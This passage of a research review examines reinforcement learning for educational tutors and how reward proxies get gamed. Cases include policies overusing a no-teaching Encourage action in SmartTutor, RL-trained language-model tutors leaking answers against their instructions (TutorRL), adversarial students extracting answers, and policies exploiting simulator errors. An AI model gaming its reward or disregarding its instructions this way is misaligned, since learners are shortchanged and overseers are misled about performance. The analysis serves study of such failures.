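Here $m$ is the number of players, $r_{i,t}$ is the reward from player $i$ at step $t$, and the fraction is the new policy's probability of making the choices that player received, divided by the random policy $q$'s probability of making them. If the random policy picked between two concepts at each of the first two steps, it had a one in four chance of producing any particular pair. A player who got the pair that the new policy would have chosen therefore counts four times, and players who got other pairs count zero. The method's estimate of the new policy's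 reward is correct on average, but it doesn't measure learning if the reward leaves learning out.

A live test split 2,000 players equally among four ways of ordering a game's concepts. The learned policy earned 32% more reward than either a random order or the order the game's designers had chosen and playtested. The difference was 0.38 concepts per player, or roughly one extra level.

The learned policy seems to have sorted players by how they did in the introduction. Those who did well apparently went on to a concept about halves, and those who did poorly got spatial puzzles with no mathematics, although Mandel and colleagues found this hard to confirm. This sorting might be good teaching, since weaker players may need to get used to the lasers before they can think about fractions. It would also earn points from players about to quit, because a concept without mathematics earned as many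 points as one with it. The researchers had trained a neural network to select the records that best predicted how soon a player would leave, so the policy chose concepts based on signs of quitting and had no direct information about what a player understood.

A fractions test at the end of the game would not have settled whether players learned more. If a policy keeps more weak players to the end, more of them take the test, so the average score could fall even if every player learned more. The researchers would have needed to test everyone who started, including those who left.

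### Engagement as a route to learning

Some developers use a simpler kind of reinforcement learning called a multi-armed bandit. The algorithm tries several options, tracks the average reward from each, and shifts towards the best, without considering how one choice affects later ones. *Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem* (Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that compared bandits with random assignment for choosing a game's design. The bandits made the search for a good design more efficient, but the researchers concluded that people had to stay involved to make sure the system was optimising the right metric.

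Their warning matters for educational games because players often stay longer when a game is easy. A bandit rewarded for playing time could remove the difficulty the game needs to teach anything. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026) describes the same risk for rewards based on completion or time on task, and adds that a reward for accuracy could lead a policy to repeat similar scenarios until learners succeed by matching patterns. The paper offers these cases as hypothetical illustrations.

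Data from a much larger system show that different rewards do favour different teaching. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) studied the free online science courses of the CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit. When students get a practice question wrong, the system shows one piece of help, such as a hint or the definition of a key word, and asks them to try again. The study used data from a million students to estimate the effects of about 43,000 of these pieces of help.

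There were trade-offs between policies trained to make the second attempt succeed and policies trained to get students to complete the session. The help that most improved the second attempt was not always the best for later questions. A hint that nearly gives away the answer would have this effect, but so would a clear explanation of something that never comes up again. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that the policy had found a shortcut.

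Schmucker and colleagues responded by choosing a separate training objective for each question, to improve both the second attempt and the rest of the session. Across 166,000 live practice sessions, their policy did significantly better than one that picked help at random. Both outcomes are measured during practice, and the experiments in the previous section showed that good performance during practice can hide poor learning.

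The best evidence in favour of engagement comes from a trial with 770 high school students learning introductory Python. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a tutor chatbot combined with a learned problem sequence raised end-of-semester exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations without extra teaching time. The gain seems to have come from students engaging more with the practice problems.

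In this trial, engagement went together with learning that lasted until a later exam. This is plausibly because many students would otherwise have practised little, so there was idle time to fill, as there was for the invented tutor that began by wasting four sessions in ten. The trial does not show what happens when students are already working hard and a policy can raise engagement only by making the work more pleasant. It is evidence that engagement can cause learning, but to be a good reward, engagement must also stay tied to learning while a policy tries to maximise it, which is a harder condition to meet.

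### A policy that gave slightly more quizzes

*PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) used a simulation to test how a policy would teach if neither its reward nor its simulated student accounted for forgetting. The student's mastery of each concept starts at level 0, can rise to level 3, and never falls. The policy can teach, quiz or review. It loses 1 point for each step and 0.2 for each wrong quiz answer, and gains 1 for each correct answer and 500 for bringing every concept to level 3.

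Hallmark trained one policy that tracked only the student's overall progress and another that tracked each concept separately. The first brought students to full mastery in 25.25 steps on average and the second in 26.14, compared with 37.33 for a fixed cycle of teaching, quizzing and reviewing. Quizzes made up 36.1% of the first policy's actions and 38.6% of the second's. Hallmark calls this a quiz-dominant policy that puts immediate reward ahead of durable learning.

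The policy quizzed only a little more often than an even split among its three actions, with a quiz share about 3 to 5 percentage points above 33.3%. It chose at random one time in ten to explore, which pulls the shares towards a third, but removing those random choices raises the quiz share only to between 36% and 39%. Because the lessons became shorter, the number of quizzes fell from about 12 per lesson under the fixed cycle to 9 or 10. Reviews fell further, from about 12 to 8.

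The 1 point for a correct answer is also a weak explanation for what preference there was. Hallmark's policy discounts future reward by 10% per step, so 25 steps before the end of a lesson, a one-step delay reduces the present value of the 500-point bonus by about 3.6 points, more than a correct quiz answer earns. These rewards push the policy mainly towards speed, and the point for a correct answer should matter only when quizzing moves the student forward about as fast as the alternatives.

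A preference for quizzing would not necessarily be bad for memory either. Hallmark defines the quiz as a retrieval-based assessment, and in the experiment by Thompson, Wenger and Bartling, people who tested themselves forgot far less than people who restudied. The simulated student forgets nothing, so the simulation could not measure this benefit, and it made sense for a policy to cut back on reviews. The simulation therefore supports Hallmark's conclusion that designers who want a policy to space out its reviews have to include forgetting in the simulated student or in the reward.

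Two of the reported figures are hard to reconcile with the description of the program. A lesson of about 25 steps that ends with the bonus should earn at least 470 points, but the paper gives averages of 123 and 126. A baseline that picked its actions at random averaged the same 37.33 steps in all ten runs. The policy may have been trained on different rewards from the ones Hallmark lists.

### SmartTutor and the Encourage action

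None of these studies recorded a policy choosing an action known to teach nothing. Olukola and Rahimi built SmartTutor, a simulation in which a policy could make that choice. It covers 27 Python programming concepts linked by prerequisites, and its three kinds of simulated student (struggling, average and advanced) start with different amounts of knowledge and learn at different rates.

The tutor has eight actions. Olukola and Rahimi assigned each one a cognitive demand between 0 and 1, based on how much thinking it requires from the student. Encourage has a demand of 0 and adds nothing to mastery, but it raises the student's engagement by up to 0.8, the largest boost of any action.

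They compared four conditions:

- The engagement-only policy earned reward for increases in engagement.
- The mastery-only policy earned reward for increases in mastery.
- The mixed policy's reward gave engagement a weight of 30%, mastery 50%, and the suitability of the action for the student 20%.
- The constrained policy had the mixed reward and two rules. It could teach a concept only once the student had mastered the prerequisites, and its actions had to have an average demand of at least 0.4 over any ten steps.

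Each condition ran for 30 sessions, ten with each kind of student. Each session had 150 interactions, for a total of 18,000 across all conditions. The table shows how often each policy chose each action, in per cent.

| Action (demand) | Engagement only | Mastery only | Mixed | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage (0.0) | 25.8 | 1.9 | 32.6 | 12.2 |
| Simple explanation (0.2) | 16.6 | 27.3 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
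| Hint (0.3) | 26.8 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 14.2 |
| Detailed explanation (0.4) | 3.3 | 40.2 | 5.7 | 13.5 |
| Knowledge check (0.5) | 2.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| Example (0.5) | 20.6 | 11.0 | 30.0 | 18.4 |
| Exercise (0.8) | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| Challenge (1.0) | 1.3 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| Average demand | 0.281 | 0.393 | 0.308 | 0.433 |

The engagement-only policy used Encourage 25% of the time, twice the share it would get from an even split among eight actions. Surprisingly, the mixed policy used it even more often, although half the weight in its reward was on mastery.

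Olukola and Rahimi suggest that Encourage was a safe choice because it gave a dependable reward when the mastery gain from teaching was small or uncertain. They calculate this reward as 0.24, an engagement boost of 0.8 times a weight of 0.3. Their calculation omits the reward scaling, and including it strengthens their explanation. The program multiplies engagement by 3 and mastery by 100 before applying the weights, so Encourage is worth up to $0.3\times3\times0.8=0.72$. The mastery-only policy raised mastery by an average of about 0.0032 per interaction, a gain worth only $0.5\times100\times0.0032$, or about 0.16, in the mixed reward.

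So the label of 50% mastery was misleading. At its full boost, Encourage earned more than four times as much reward as the mastery gain from an average step by the policy most strongly geared to raising mastery, and the mixed policy behaved roughly as its reward favored. Ignoring any engagement that teaching itself produces, the two would have earned equal reward only if mastery had been weighted about seven and a half times as heavily as engagement, but the actual ratio was less than two to one. Olukola and Rahimi tried only one set of weights, and this arithmetic suggests that others could have given quite different results.

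The mechanism explains why the mixed policy used Encourage often, but not why it did so more than the engagement-only policy, which was rewarded only for the engagement that Encourage boosts. Chance may have contributed. When Olukola and Rahimi removed the demand rule from the constrained policy, some sessions used a single action almost throughout. One gave 137 simple explanations in 150 interactions, another gave 140 examples, and a third gave 133 encouragements. In the table, the mixed policy used Encourage about 300 more times than the engagement-only policy, and three or four sessions like the third would be enough to produce that gap.

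A policy that repeats simple explanations 137 times is probably not exploiting engagement, either. Olukola and Rahimi think the program fixed on whichever action had earned the most reward early in training. If so, some of SmartTutor's strange behaviour would reflect weak policies rather than reward hacking.

### A severity index for reward hacking

To compare the conditions with a single number, Olukola and Rahimi propose the Reward Hacking Severity Index. It multiplies how much reward a policy earned by how often it broke three rules:

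$$\text{RHSI}(\pi)=\frac{\hat V^{\pi}}{\hat V^{*}}\times\sqrt{\frac{v_2^2+v_3^2+v_4^2}{3}}$$

The first factor is the policy's total reward per session divided by the highest total in any condition. The second factor combines three violation rates, each between 0 and 1. $v_2$ is the share of ten-step windows with too little progress in mastery, and $v_3$ is the share with an average demand below 0.4. $v_4$ is the share of steps at which accumulated engagement reward exceeded accumulated mastery reward by more than 20%, after the program put both on a common scale. The prerequisite rule does not affect the second factor because Olukola and Rahimi treat its violation rate as zero in every condition.

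The constrained policy's index is $0.433\times0.237=0.10$. The first factor is the 64.42 it earned per session divided by the highest total, 148.84. The second combines its violation rates of 0.214, 0.058 and 0.345. A policy that earns nothing or breaks no rules has an index of zero.

| Policy | Share of top reward | Combined violations | Index | Index without the demand rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
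| Engagement only | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.645 | 0.611 |
| Mixed | 0.524 | 0.606 | 0.317 | 0.323 |
| Mastery only | 0.319 | 0.328 | 0.105 | 0.093 |
| Constrained | 0.433 | 0.237 | 0.102 | 0.124 |

By this measure, the two rules cut hacking by two thirds compared with the mixed reward alone, a statistically significant difference. But the index favors the constrained policy because it counts violations of the demand rule, which the policy's own program enforced during training. The last column recalculates the index from the other two violation rates. The constrained policy is still far better than the mixed one, so enforcing the rule improved more than compliance with that rule. However, the constrained policy loses its narrow lead over the mastery-only policy. That lead also depends on the exact threshold. When Olukola and Rahimi rescored the same sessions with a minimum demand of 0.45 instead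 of 0.40, the mastery-only policy came out ahead.

The reward factor has a deeper problem, which is that it compares rewards measured in different units. The top reward, 148.84, is the engagement-only policy's engagement multiplied by 3, while the mastery-only policy's reward is its mastery multiplied by 100. If the designers had multiplied mastery by 200, the mastery-only policy's reward would have doubled and its index would have risen from 0.105 to 0.21, even if it had chosen the same actions. The index can rank policies trained on the same reward, such as the mixed and constrained ones, but its comparisons between different rewards depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

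The simulation also lacks a random policy, which would have been a useful baseline. Choosing evenly among the eight actions gives an average demand of 0.46, higher than in any of the four conditions, and uses Encourage 12.5% of the time. The constrained policy's choices look similar, with Encourage at 12.2% and no action above 18.4%. It may have learned when each action was useful, or the rules may have forced it to vary its actions, and the action shares alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

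Results from removing one rule at a time are also hard to interpret. Without the demand rule, the index rose to 0.264. Without the prerequisite rule, it rose to 0.240, mainly because average demand fell below 0.4 in 60% of windows, even though the demand rule was supposed to still apply in those sessions. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that prerequisites had kept the policy's choices varied, but that would not explain how demand could fall below an enforced minimum in most windows. Their later paper, *MC-CPO* (2026), moves the limits into the training objective.

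### Did the simulated students learn less?

The index measures conduct, so any harm from hacking would have to show up in the mastery gains. In the main results, the constrained policy raised mean mastery by 0.013 for struggling students, 0.017 for average students and 0.022 for advanced students. The mixed policy raised it by 0.010, 0.012 and 0.016. The constrained policy's gains are about a third larger, but none of the differences is statistically significant, and with only ten sessions for each kind of student, a real difference could easily go undetected. In the paper's appendix, the differences for struggling and average students favour the mixed policy. Olukola and Rahimi describe the mixed policy's failure as one of behaviour more than of learning outcomes.

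The mixed policy spent a third of its time on an action that teaches nothing, yet surprisingly did little measurable harm. One possible reason is that it spent almost another third on examples, which may have taught enough to make up for some of the loss. Another is that nobody learned much. In 150 interactions, no policy brought a struggling student to mastery of a single concept, and even the advanced students mastered at most one of the 27.

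The simulation assumes that Encourage teaches nothing. Olukola and Rahimi call this a worst case and note that timely encouragement may keep a struggling student going. The simulation can't test this, because every session lasts 150 interactions however engaged the student is. Refraction's players could leave, and in the Python trial the exam gains seem to have come from students engaging more with their practice. If SmartTutor's students could also give up, some encouragement would increase mastery, and the policy would have to learn how much to give. SmartTutor shows that a policy will overuse an action that raises its reward without teaching, but it doesn't show how often real tutors have such an action.

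The mastery-only policy avoided Encourage without any rules. It did about as well as the constrained policy on mastery and nearly matched it on the index. Two thirds of its actions were explanations, and it gave students few exercises. Even so, these results make rewarding mastery look like the obvious remedy for a bad proxy.

The mastery-only condition worked well because it rewarded exactly what the simulation counts as learning. The simulator stores each student's mastery as a number and can reward the policy whenever that number rises. With a real student, the program would have only an estimate of mastery, which a policy can inflate.

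## Why do conversational tutors learn to give away the answer?

Instead of relying on a mastery estimate, a tutoring program can give the student a problem after the lesson and check the answer. Several research groups have trained conversational tutors with rewards based on this kind of test. The easiest way for a tutor to raise its reward is to tell the student the answer before the test. This is a form of answer leakage, in which a tutor states the solution or leaves the student only a trivial step.

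Language models tend to give away answers even before reinforcement learning begins. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) give two reasons in *The Assistance Dilemma*. The text that models learn from leans heavily towards questions followed by answers, and later training on human ratings favours replies that help immediately over questions that help several turns later. Reinforcement learning can weaken this tendency or make it much stronger, depending on the reward.

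### Training a tutor on a simulated student

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used a method now known as TutorRL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, as a tutor. The student is another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not change during training. The two discuss mathematics problems that the student solves between 1% and 60% of the time when working alone. On average, the student model solves about a quarter of these problems and the tutor model about two thirds.

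For each problem, the program runs eight conversations of up to 16 turns. Each opens with either the student's attempt at the problem or a question from the tutor. The tutor's instructions include the problem but not its solution, and forbid revealing the answer. The student's instructions mention a test at the end and recommend working with the tutor.

After each conversation, the student writes eight full solutions to the same problem with the whole conversation still in view. The share it gets right is the solve rate, $r_{\text{sol}}$. A third language model then judges the conversation, twice for leakage and twice for helpfulness. The verdict, $r_{\text{ped}}$, is 1 if all four judgements are favourable and 0 otherwise. The reward is

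$$r=r_{\text{sol}}+(r_{\text{ped}}-1)\,\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty that the designer chooses. A conversation that satisfies the judges earns its solve rate, and one that doesn't earns its solve rate minus $\lambda$. (Small extra terms reward correct formatting and ending a conversation early.) The program compares the eight rewards and adjusts the tutor to make conversations like the better ones more likely.

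Tutors learn to leak answers because the student is retested on the same problem with the full conversation in view. If the tutor has written the answer there, the student only has to copy it, so stating the answer is rewarded at least as much as giving an explanation that leads to it. Hiding the conversation during the retest would not have worked, because a frozen student retains nothing from it and would have done no better than on its first attempt.

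### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the tutor knows the right answer and the student always copies it. The solve rate is 1, the judges reject the conversation, and leaking earns $1-\lambda$. Suppose also that honest guidance satisfies the judges and leaves the student solving the problem in 40% of attempts, for a reward of 0.4. Leaking pays as long as

$$1-\lambda>0.4$$

so guidance earns more only once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6.

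A penalty slightly below that threshold does little to discourage leaking. The training algorithm, GRPO, scores each conversation by subtracting the average reward of its group of eight from the conversation's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of the eight conversations leak. With $\lambda=0.5$, they earn 0.5 each against 0.4 for the others, and their scores are +1.73 against −0.58. With no penalty, they earn 1 against 0.4, a gap six times as wide, but the division cancels the difference and the scores are the same. In practice, solve rates from eight attempts are noisy, which can obscure a narrow gap, but on average the tutor still moves towards leaking.

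The threshold also varies between problems. If a problem is so hard that guidance raises the student's success rate to only 10%, leaking earns more reward until $\lambda$ exceeds 0.9. If guidance raises it to 80%, a penalty above 0.2 is enough. A single penalty for all problems could therefore produce a tutor that guides students through easy problems and tells them the answers to hard ones. Lenient judges also raise the threshold. If they catch only half of the leaks, the expected penalty is halved, so the threshold in the first example doubles from 0.6 to 1.2.

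The tutor's own mistakes lower the penalty needed to deter leaking. This tutor has to work out each answer itself and is right about 66% of the time, so giving away an answer earns roughly $0.66-\lambda$, and the threshold in the example drops to 0.26. A tutor that is better at mathematics gains more from leaking, so it needs a larger penalty unless its guidance improves by as much as its answers do.

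Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a stricter "hard" version, in which any conversation the judges reject gets a reward of $-\lambda$, regardless of its solve rate. Leaking the answer can then increase the tutor's reward only if the judges miss it.

### Solve rates and leakage

The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems. To make it harder for a tutor to benefit from the training judge's blind spots, they had a model from a different family, Gemma 3 27B, count the leaks.

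| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Conversations with leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| $\lambda=0$ | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| $\lambda=0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| $\lambda=1.0$ | 24.7 | 18.4 |
| $\lambda=1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| $\lambda=1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| Hard version, $\lambda=1.0$ | 12.6 | 5.3 |
| Judges' verdict only | 7.6 | 3.4 |

Without a penalty for giving away the answer, training tripled both the gain in solve rate and the leakage, even though the tutor's instructions still forbade giving the answer. The student went from solving about a quarter of the problems to about 60%, close to the tutor's own success rate, as one would expect if the student was mostly copying. A separate model that scores teaching quality rated this tutor well below the untrained one. Nobody measured what a person would have learned from either tutor, but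 students in the Turkish school trial who had mostly asked a chatbot for answers did worse on the exam, which is a reason to expect harm.

With a modest penalty of $\lambda=0.5$, the tutor leaked slightly less than the untrained model and raised the solve rate nearly three times as much. Leakage fell steeply between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=0.5$, which suggests that the typical threshold was well below the 0.6 of the worked example, as expected given that the tutor's answers were unreliable. At $\lambda=1.5$, the tutor raised the solve rate almost twice as much as the untrained model did, with less than a fifth of the leakage.

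Among the trained tutors, lower leakage mostly came with lower solve rates. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe the results as tracing a Pareto frontier, the set of options that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. But the tutor trained with a penalty of 1.0 did worse on both measures than the ones trained at 0.75 and 1.25. Its leakage was 18.4%, compared with 10.6% at 0.75. Each tutor was tested on 500 conversations, so chance in the test sample is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Variation between training runs could explain it, and the researchers warn that this kind of training can be unstable. A designer therefore can't tell from the value of $\lambda$ how much a tutor will leak, and has to measure each trained tutor.

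At the far end, a tutor rewarded only for the judges' verdict rarely leaked and helped the student less than the untrained model did.

### Answers in pieces

A tutor can do a student's thinking without stating the final answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors trained with low penalties often used fragments of the answer, such as "2+3=?". In a word problem, the hard part may be working out that you need to add 2 and 3. A tutor that asks for the sum has already done that part and left the student only the addition.

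Leaked solutions are harder to catch when the tutor gives them in pieces. The leakage judge is instructed to reject a tutor who gives the full answer at the start, reveals all the key steps in one message without involving the student, or walks through the whole solution without meaningful engagement, but to allow one who corrects mistakes and clarifies ideas gradually. A long series of tiny questions spreads the solution over many messages and gets a reply to each, so a judge could accept it even if the student never made a decision.

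One of the researchers' own examples of good guidance, from the tutor trained at $\lambda=0.75$, comes close to this. In the problem, someone means to square a number on a calculator but presses the square-root key and gets 9. The number was 81, so the right answer is 81 squared, or 6,561. The tutor told the student the original number must be 9 squared and asked what 9 squared was. When the student replied 81, the tutor said that 81 was the correct answer, added that it was not giving the answer away, and congratulated the student for working it out alone.

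The tutor made the main inference, left the student a multiplication to do, and then gave a wrong final answer. This conversation would probably have earned a low reward, because the student would have written 81 on the retest. But neither judge was told to check the mathematics. If the tutor's last step had been right, the same style of teaching could have earned full marks.

### One tutor, several leakage rates

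Macina, Kapur and Sachan, two of whom had worked on TutorRL, later trained a tutor called EDUARDO with a different reward, based on problems the student has not seen. They also tested the released TutorRL tutor, which leaked in 83% of conversations, and the untrained model it came from, which leaked in 93%. In the 2025 test, the untrained model leaked in 29.3% of conversations, and tutors trained with a penalty leaked in at most 25.1%.

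Part of the gap could come from the choice of tutor. The web page for the released model, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, doesn't give the value of $\lambda$ used to train it, so we can't match it to a row of the table. But the untrained model has no $\lambda$, and its leak rate still rose from 29.3% to 93%. Most of the change must come from how the two teams ran the conversations and counted the leaks.

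| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| What the tutor must not do, according to its instructions | Reveal the answer | State the answer, or name the method or key formula, before the student has got there or made an attempt |
| Who speaks first | Student or tutor, at random | Student |
| Longest conversation | 16 turns | 22 turns |

The definition of a leak also became stricter. Under the rule Macina and colleagues wrote for training EDUARDO, a tutor leaks by stating the final answer before the student does, naming the key method before the student has tried anything, or laying out the solution so that only arithmetic remains. The rule applies even when the tutor phrases a step as a question, so "what do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling the student to factor out x. The "2+3=?" fragments, which could often pass the older rule,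 would often fail this one. If the 2026 test applied the same rule, as seems likely, the stricter definition probably explains much of the increase. Longer conversations also give a tutor more chances to leak. The teams did not apply both rules to the same conversations, so we can't say how much each difference contributed.

The stricter test also makes the benefit of training look smaller. In 2025, training with $\lambda=0.75$ cut leakage by almost two thirds. In 2026, the TutorRL tutor leaked only about a tenth less often than the untrained model. That difference is too large to be sampling error, but it suggests that training mainly taught the tutor to avoid stating the answer outright, and did less to teach it to leave the thinking to the student.

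*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) found that the same tutor's leak rate could be low or high depending on the student. The paper counted only disclosures of the final answer. The TutorRL tutor leaked in 17% of conversations with a simulated student instructed to extract the answer, and in 83% with a student model trained to extract it. The 83% matches the EDUARDO figure only by coincidence. Without TutorRL's training, the model leaked in 14% and 82% of conversations, so the training gave no protection against a determined student, although the trained tutor leaked later, after about nine turns on average instead of six.

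The 17% figure should also be read with caution. In 66% of those conversations, the first simulated student, contrary to its instructions, gave the answer itself while working through the problem, which left the tutor little to reveal.

Studies measure leakage in different ways. Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, trained an 8-billion-parameter tutor with TutorRL's reward at $\lambda=0.75$ and found that 18% of its responses, rather than of its conversations, leaked the answer. If each of six responses had an independent 18% chance of leaking, 70% of conversations would contain a leak. Real leaks probably cluster, which would make the figure lower. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, use a graded score for leakage control on which higher is better, and their training raised it from 41.1 to 76.5. Neither result is directly comparable with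 the TutorRL percentages.

People can still label leakage consistently when they share a detailed rule. In *EduFair-Bench* (2026), three annotators refined their written rules over four rounds of workshops, then marked 180 tutor messages for leakage. Their agreement was 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement, and a language model judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.87. But the rules differ between teams, so a leakage rate means little unless we know which rule, judge and student were used to produce it.

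### When a student needs to be told

A penalty that pushes leakage towards zero does so regardless of how much help a student needs, but weaker students may learn most when the tutor supplies much of the solution, as in the earlier toy calculation.

Real conversations give this objection some support. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, analysed 1,260 sessions in which university chemistry students planned solutions with an AI tutor instructed never to solve the problem. Each further turn that a student stayed stuck lowered the odds of a fully correct answer on the next turn by 12.7%, so five more turns roughly halved them. Questions became less useful the longer a student stayed stuck, while responding directly to the student's mistake became more useful. After a scripted question had failed, 28.1% of students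 recovered on the next turn if the tutor repeated it, compared with 39.8% if the tutor addressed the error. Students who left early had typically cycled through questions about concepts without reaching the calculation.

The tutor did not choose its responses at random, so it may have addressed errors mainly when they were easy to fix. Recovery on the next turn is also immediate performance, not lasting learning, and explaining a mistake reveals much less than giving the final answer. The findings support giving more specific help the longer a student stays stuck, which a ban on direct answers does not produce by itself. When Ahtisham and colleagues replayed 150 of these moments to a tutor whose only restriction was not to give direct answers, it asked a follow-up question every time.

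The TutorRL comparisons also seem to be evidence against withholding answers. They include two versions of LearnLM, Google's model tuned for teaching. One leaked the answer in 2.6% of conversations and raised the solve rate by 1.5 points, and the other leaked it in 0.9% and raised the solve rate by 4.3 points. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model raised it by 11.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may avoid leaking so strictly that it fails students who need more direct guidance.

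But the solve rate comes from a retest that favours tutors that give away answers. Withholding answers also doesn't always lead to a low score. Lee and colleagues instructed several larger models to tutor, without further training. GPT-5.2 raised the solve rate by 29 points with no leaks, while Gemini 3 Pro leaked in 39% of its responses and raised it by 1 point. The judge was a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and may have missed subtler leaks. Zhao and colleagues found that the related GPT-5 withheld direct answers but sometimes gave hints that were too transparent. Even so, the steep trade-off among the TutorRL tutors may partly reflect the limits of a small model that has few other ways to help.

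LearnLM also did much better with real pupils than its simulated results would suggest. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM. After a chat with LearnLM, 93.0% of pupils corrected their answer, compared with 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor and 65.4% after a hint. Pupils then answered the first question of the next topic without help, and 66.2%, 60.7% and 56.2% respectively got it right. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors on that question could be chance, but its lead over the hints almost certainly was not.

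Human tutors checked every message that LearnLM drafted in this trial and edited about a quarter of them. The most common edits, 44.3% of the total, adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating pupils, some of whom had lost patience with LearnLM's questions. The tutors may therefore have added some of the directness that LearnLM lacked in the simulation. TutorRL's simulated student was instructed to collaborate, so it would have been less likely to lose patience.

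## Can a policy succeed only because the simulated student is wrong?

TutorRL's tutor practised only on a language model instructed to cooperate. Such training rewards whatever works on the simulated student. If real students respond differently, a policy can earn a high reward by relying on responses they wouldn't give, without teaching them any better.

### How optimisation finds a model's errors

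The score that a policy $\pi$ achieves in simulation is the score it would achieve with real students plus the simulation's error for that policy:

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)=J_{\text{real}}(\pi)+\varepsilon(\pi)$$

Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward. It can raise that total by improving the teaching or by shifting the policy toward activities whose benefits the simulation overestimates, and a higher total doesn't show which happened.

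This problem arises even if the errors are random and average out to zero. Suppose a tutor chooses among 155 activities, each of which would add 1 point to a student's post-test score. A simulation estimates these benefits from data, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average estimate is about right, but the highest of the 155 will typically be about 2.3 points. A policy that picks the activity with the highest estimate picks the most overestimated one, and its students still gain 1 point. If the activities differ in quality, the policy can choose a poor one over a good one because the poor one's benefit was overestimated.

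Four times as much data would halve these random errors, but it wouldn't remove errors that come from the model's assumptions, such as Hallmark's assumption that students never forget.

### Mastery by guessing

In knowledge tracing, a single wrong parameter can earn a policy extra reward. Suppose a program assumes that a student has a 0.5 chance of knowing a skill at the start, a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.25 and a learning rate of 0.1. It declares mastery once its estimate passes the usual threshold of 0.95. Three right answers in a row are enough, raising the estimate to 0.80, then 0.94, then 0.985.

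A student who knows nothing can pass these three items only by guessing. If the assumed guess rate is correct, the chance is $0.25^3$, or 1.6%. If the policy chooses items that students can guess half the time, perhaps because two of the four options are obviously wrong, the chance is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%.

Suppose that half of a class knows the skill and that no one learns during the three items. Students who know the skill pass 72.9% of the time. With ordinary items, 37% of the class passes, and about 2% of those who pass don't know the skill. With the guessable items, these figures rise to 43% and about 15%. A policy rewarded for each declaration of mastery would earn about 15% more by choosing guessable items, and all of the extra reward would come from students who don't know the skill.

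If the program keeps setting items until the estimate passes 0.95, a student who fails the first three can keep guessing. In this example, four right answers in a row are enough, however low the estimate has fallen. A student who guesses half the items correctly gets such a run after 30 items on average, compared with 340 at a guess rate of 0.25.

A policy would learn which items are guessable by teaching real students and tracking which items led to mastery being declared soonest. It could not learn this from a simulated student with the same four numbers, because that student would have a 25% chance of guessing any item correctly. A policy trained in simulation instead exploits errors that make the simulated student learn or remember more than a real one.

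### Two experiments with a fractions tutor

Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill twice used simulated students to choose teaching policies for a fractions tutor, then tested the policies in schools. The tutor had 155 activities for teaching fourth and fifth graders to name, compare and add fractions. To learn how students responded, the researchers first collected data from more than 1,000 students who worked through the activities in a partly random order.

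In the first experiment, more than 300 students each used one of five policies. The researchers had evaluated the policies in advance with a single student model, which overestimated how well adaptive teaching would do. Post-test scores did not differ significantly between the policies.

Time was probably part of the reason. The simulation gave every student 40 problems, whichever policy chose them. In the classroom, students under the baseline policy completed about 48 problems on average, while those under each of the other policies completed 28 or fewer. The baseline used only one type of activity, which tended to be the quickest. Slower activities left less time for practice in a real lesson, which may have cancelled out the benefit of choosing activities more carefully.

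After this result, the researchers developed a check that *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) describes. The idea is to test a policy on student models other than the one that produced it. Each row of the matrix is a different plausible student model, fitted to data from real students, and each column is a policy. Each cell contains the average result when that policy teaches that simulated student. The scores in this table are invented:

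| Simulated student | Baseline | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, used to derive policy A | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Model 3 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

A developer who tested only on model 1 would choose policy A. The other rows suggest that policy A's advantage depends on something specific to model 1, while policy B's smaller advantage holds whichever model is right.

For the second experiment, Doroudi and colleagues fitted several models to the data from both earlier groups of students. They also let the time per problem vary, sampling from recorded times. The policy they chose gave students problems in order of average completion time, quickest first, and skipped any problem whose skills the student seemed to have mastered. The models predicted that it would beat the baseline by 0.31 to 2.23 points on a 16-point post-test, and most predicted a gain of at least 1 point.

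In a trial with 220 students, the new policy's students averaged 7.97 on the post-test and the baseline's students 8.12. The new policy's students gained slightly more from pre-test to post-test, 1.55 points against 1.32, but the difference was not significant.

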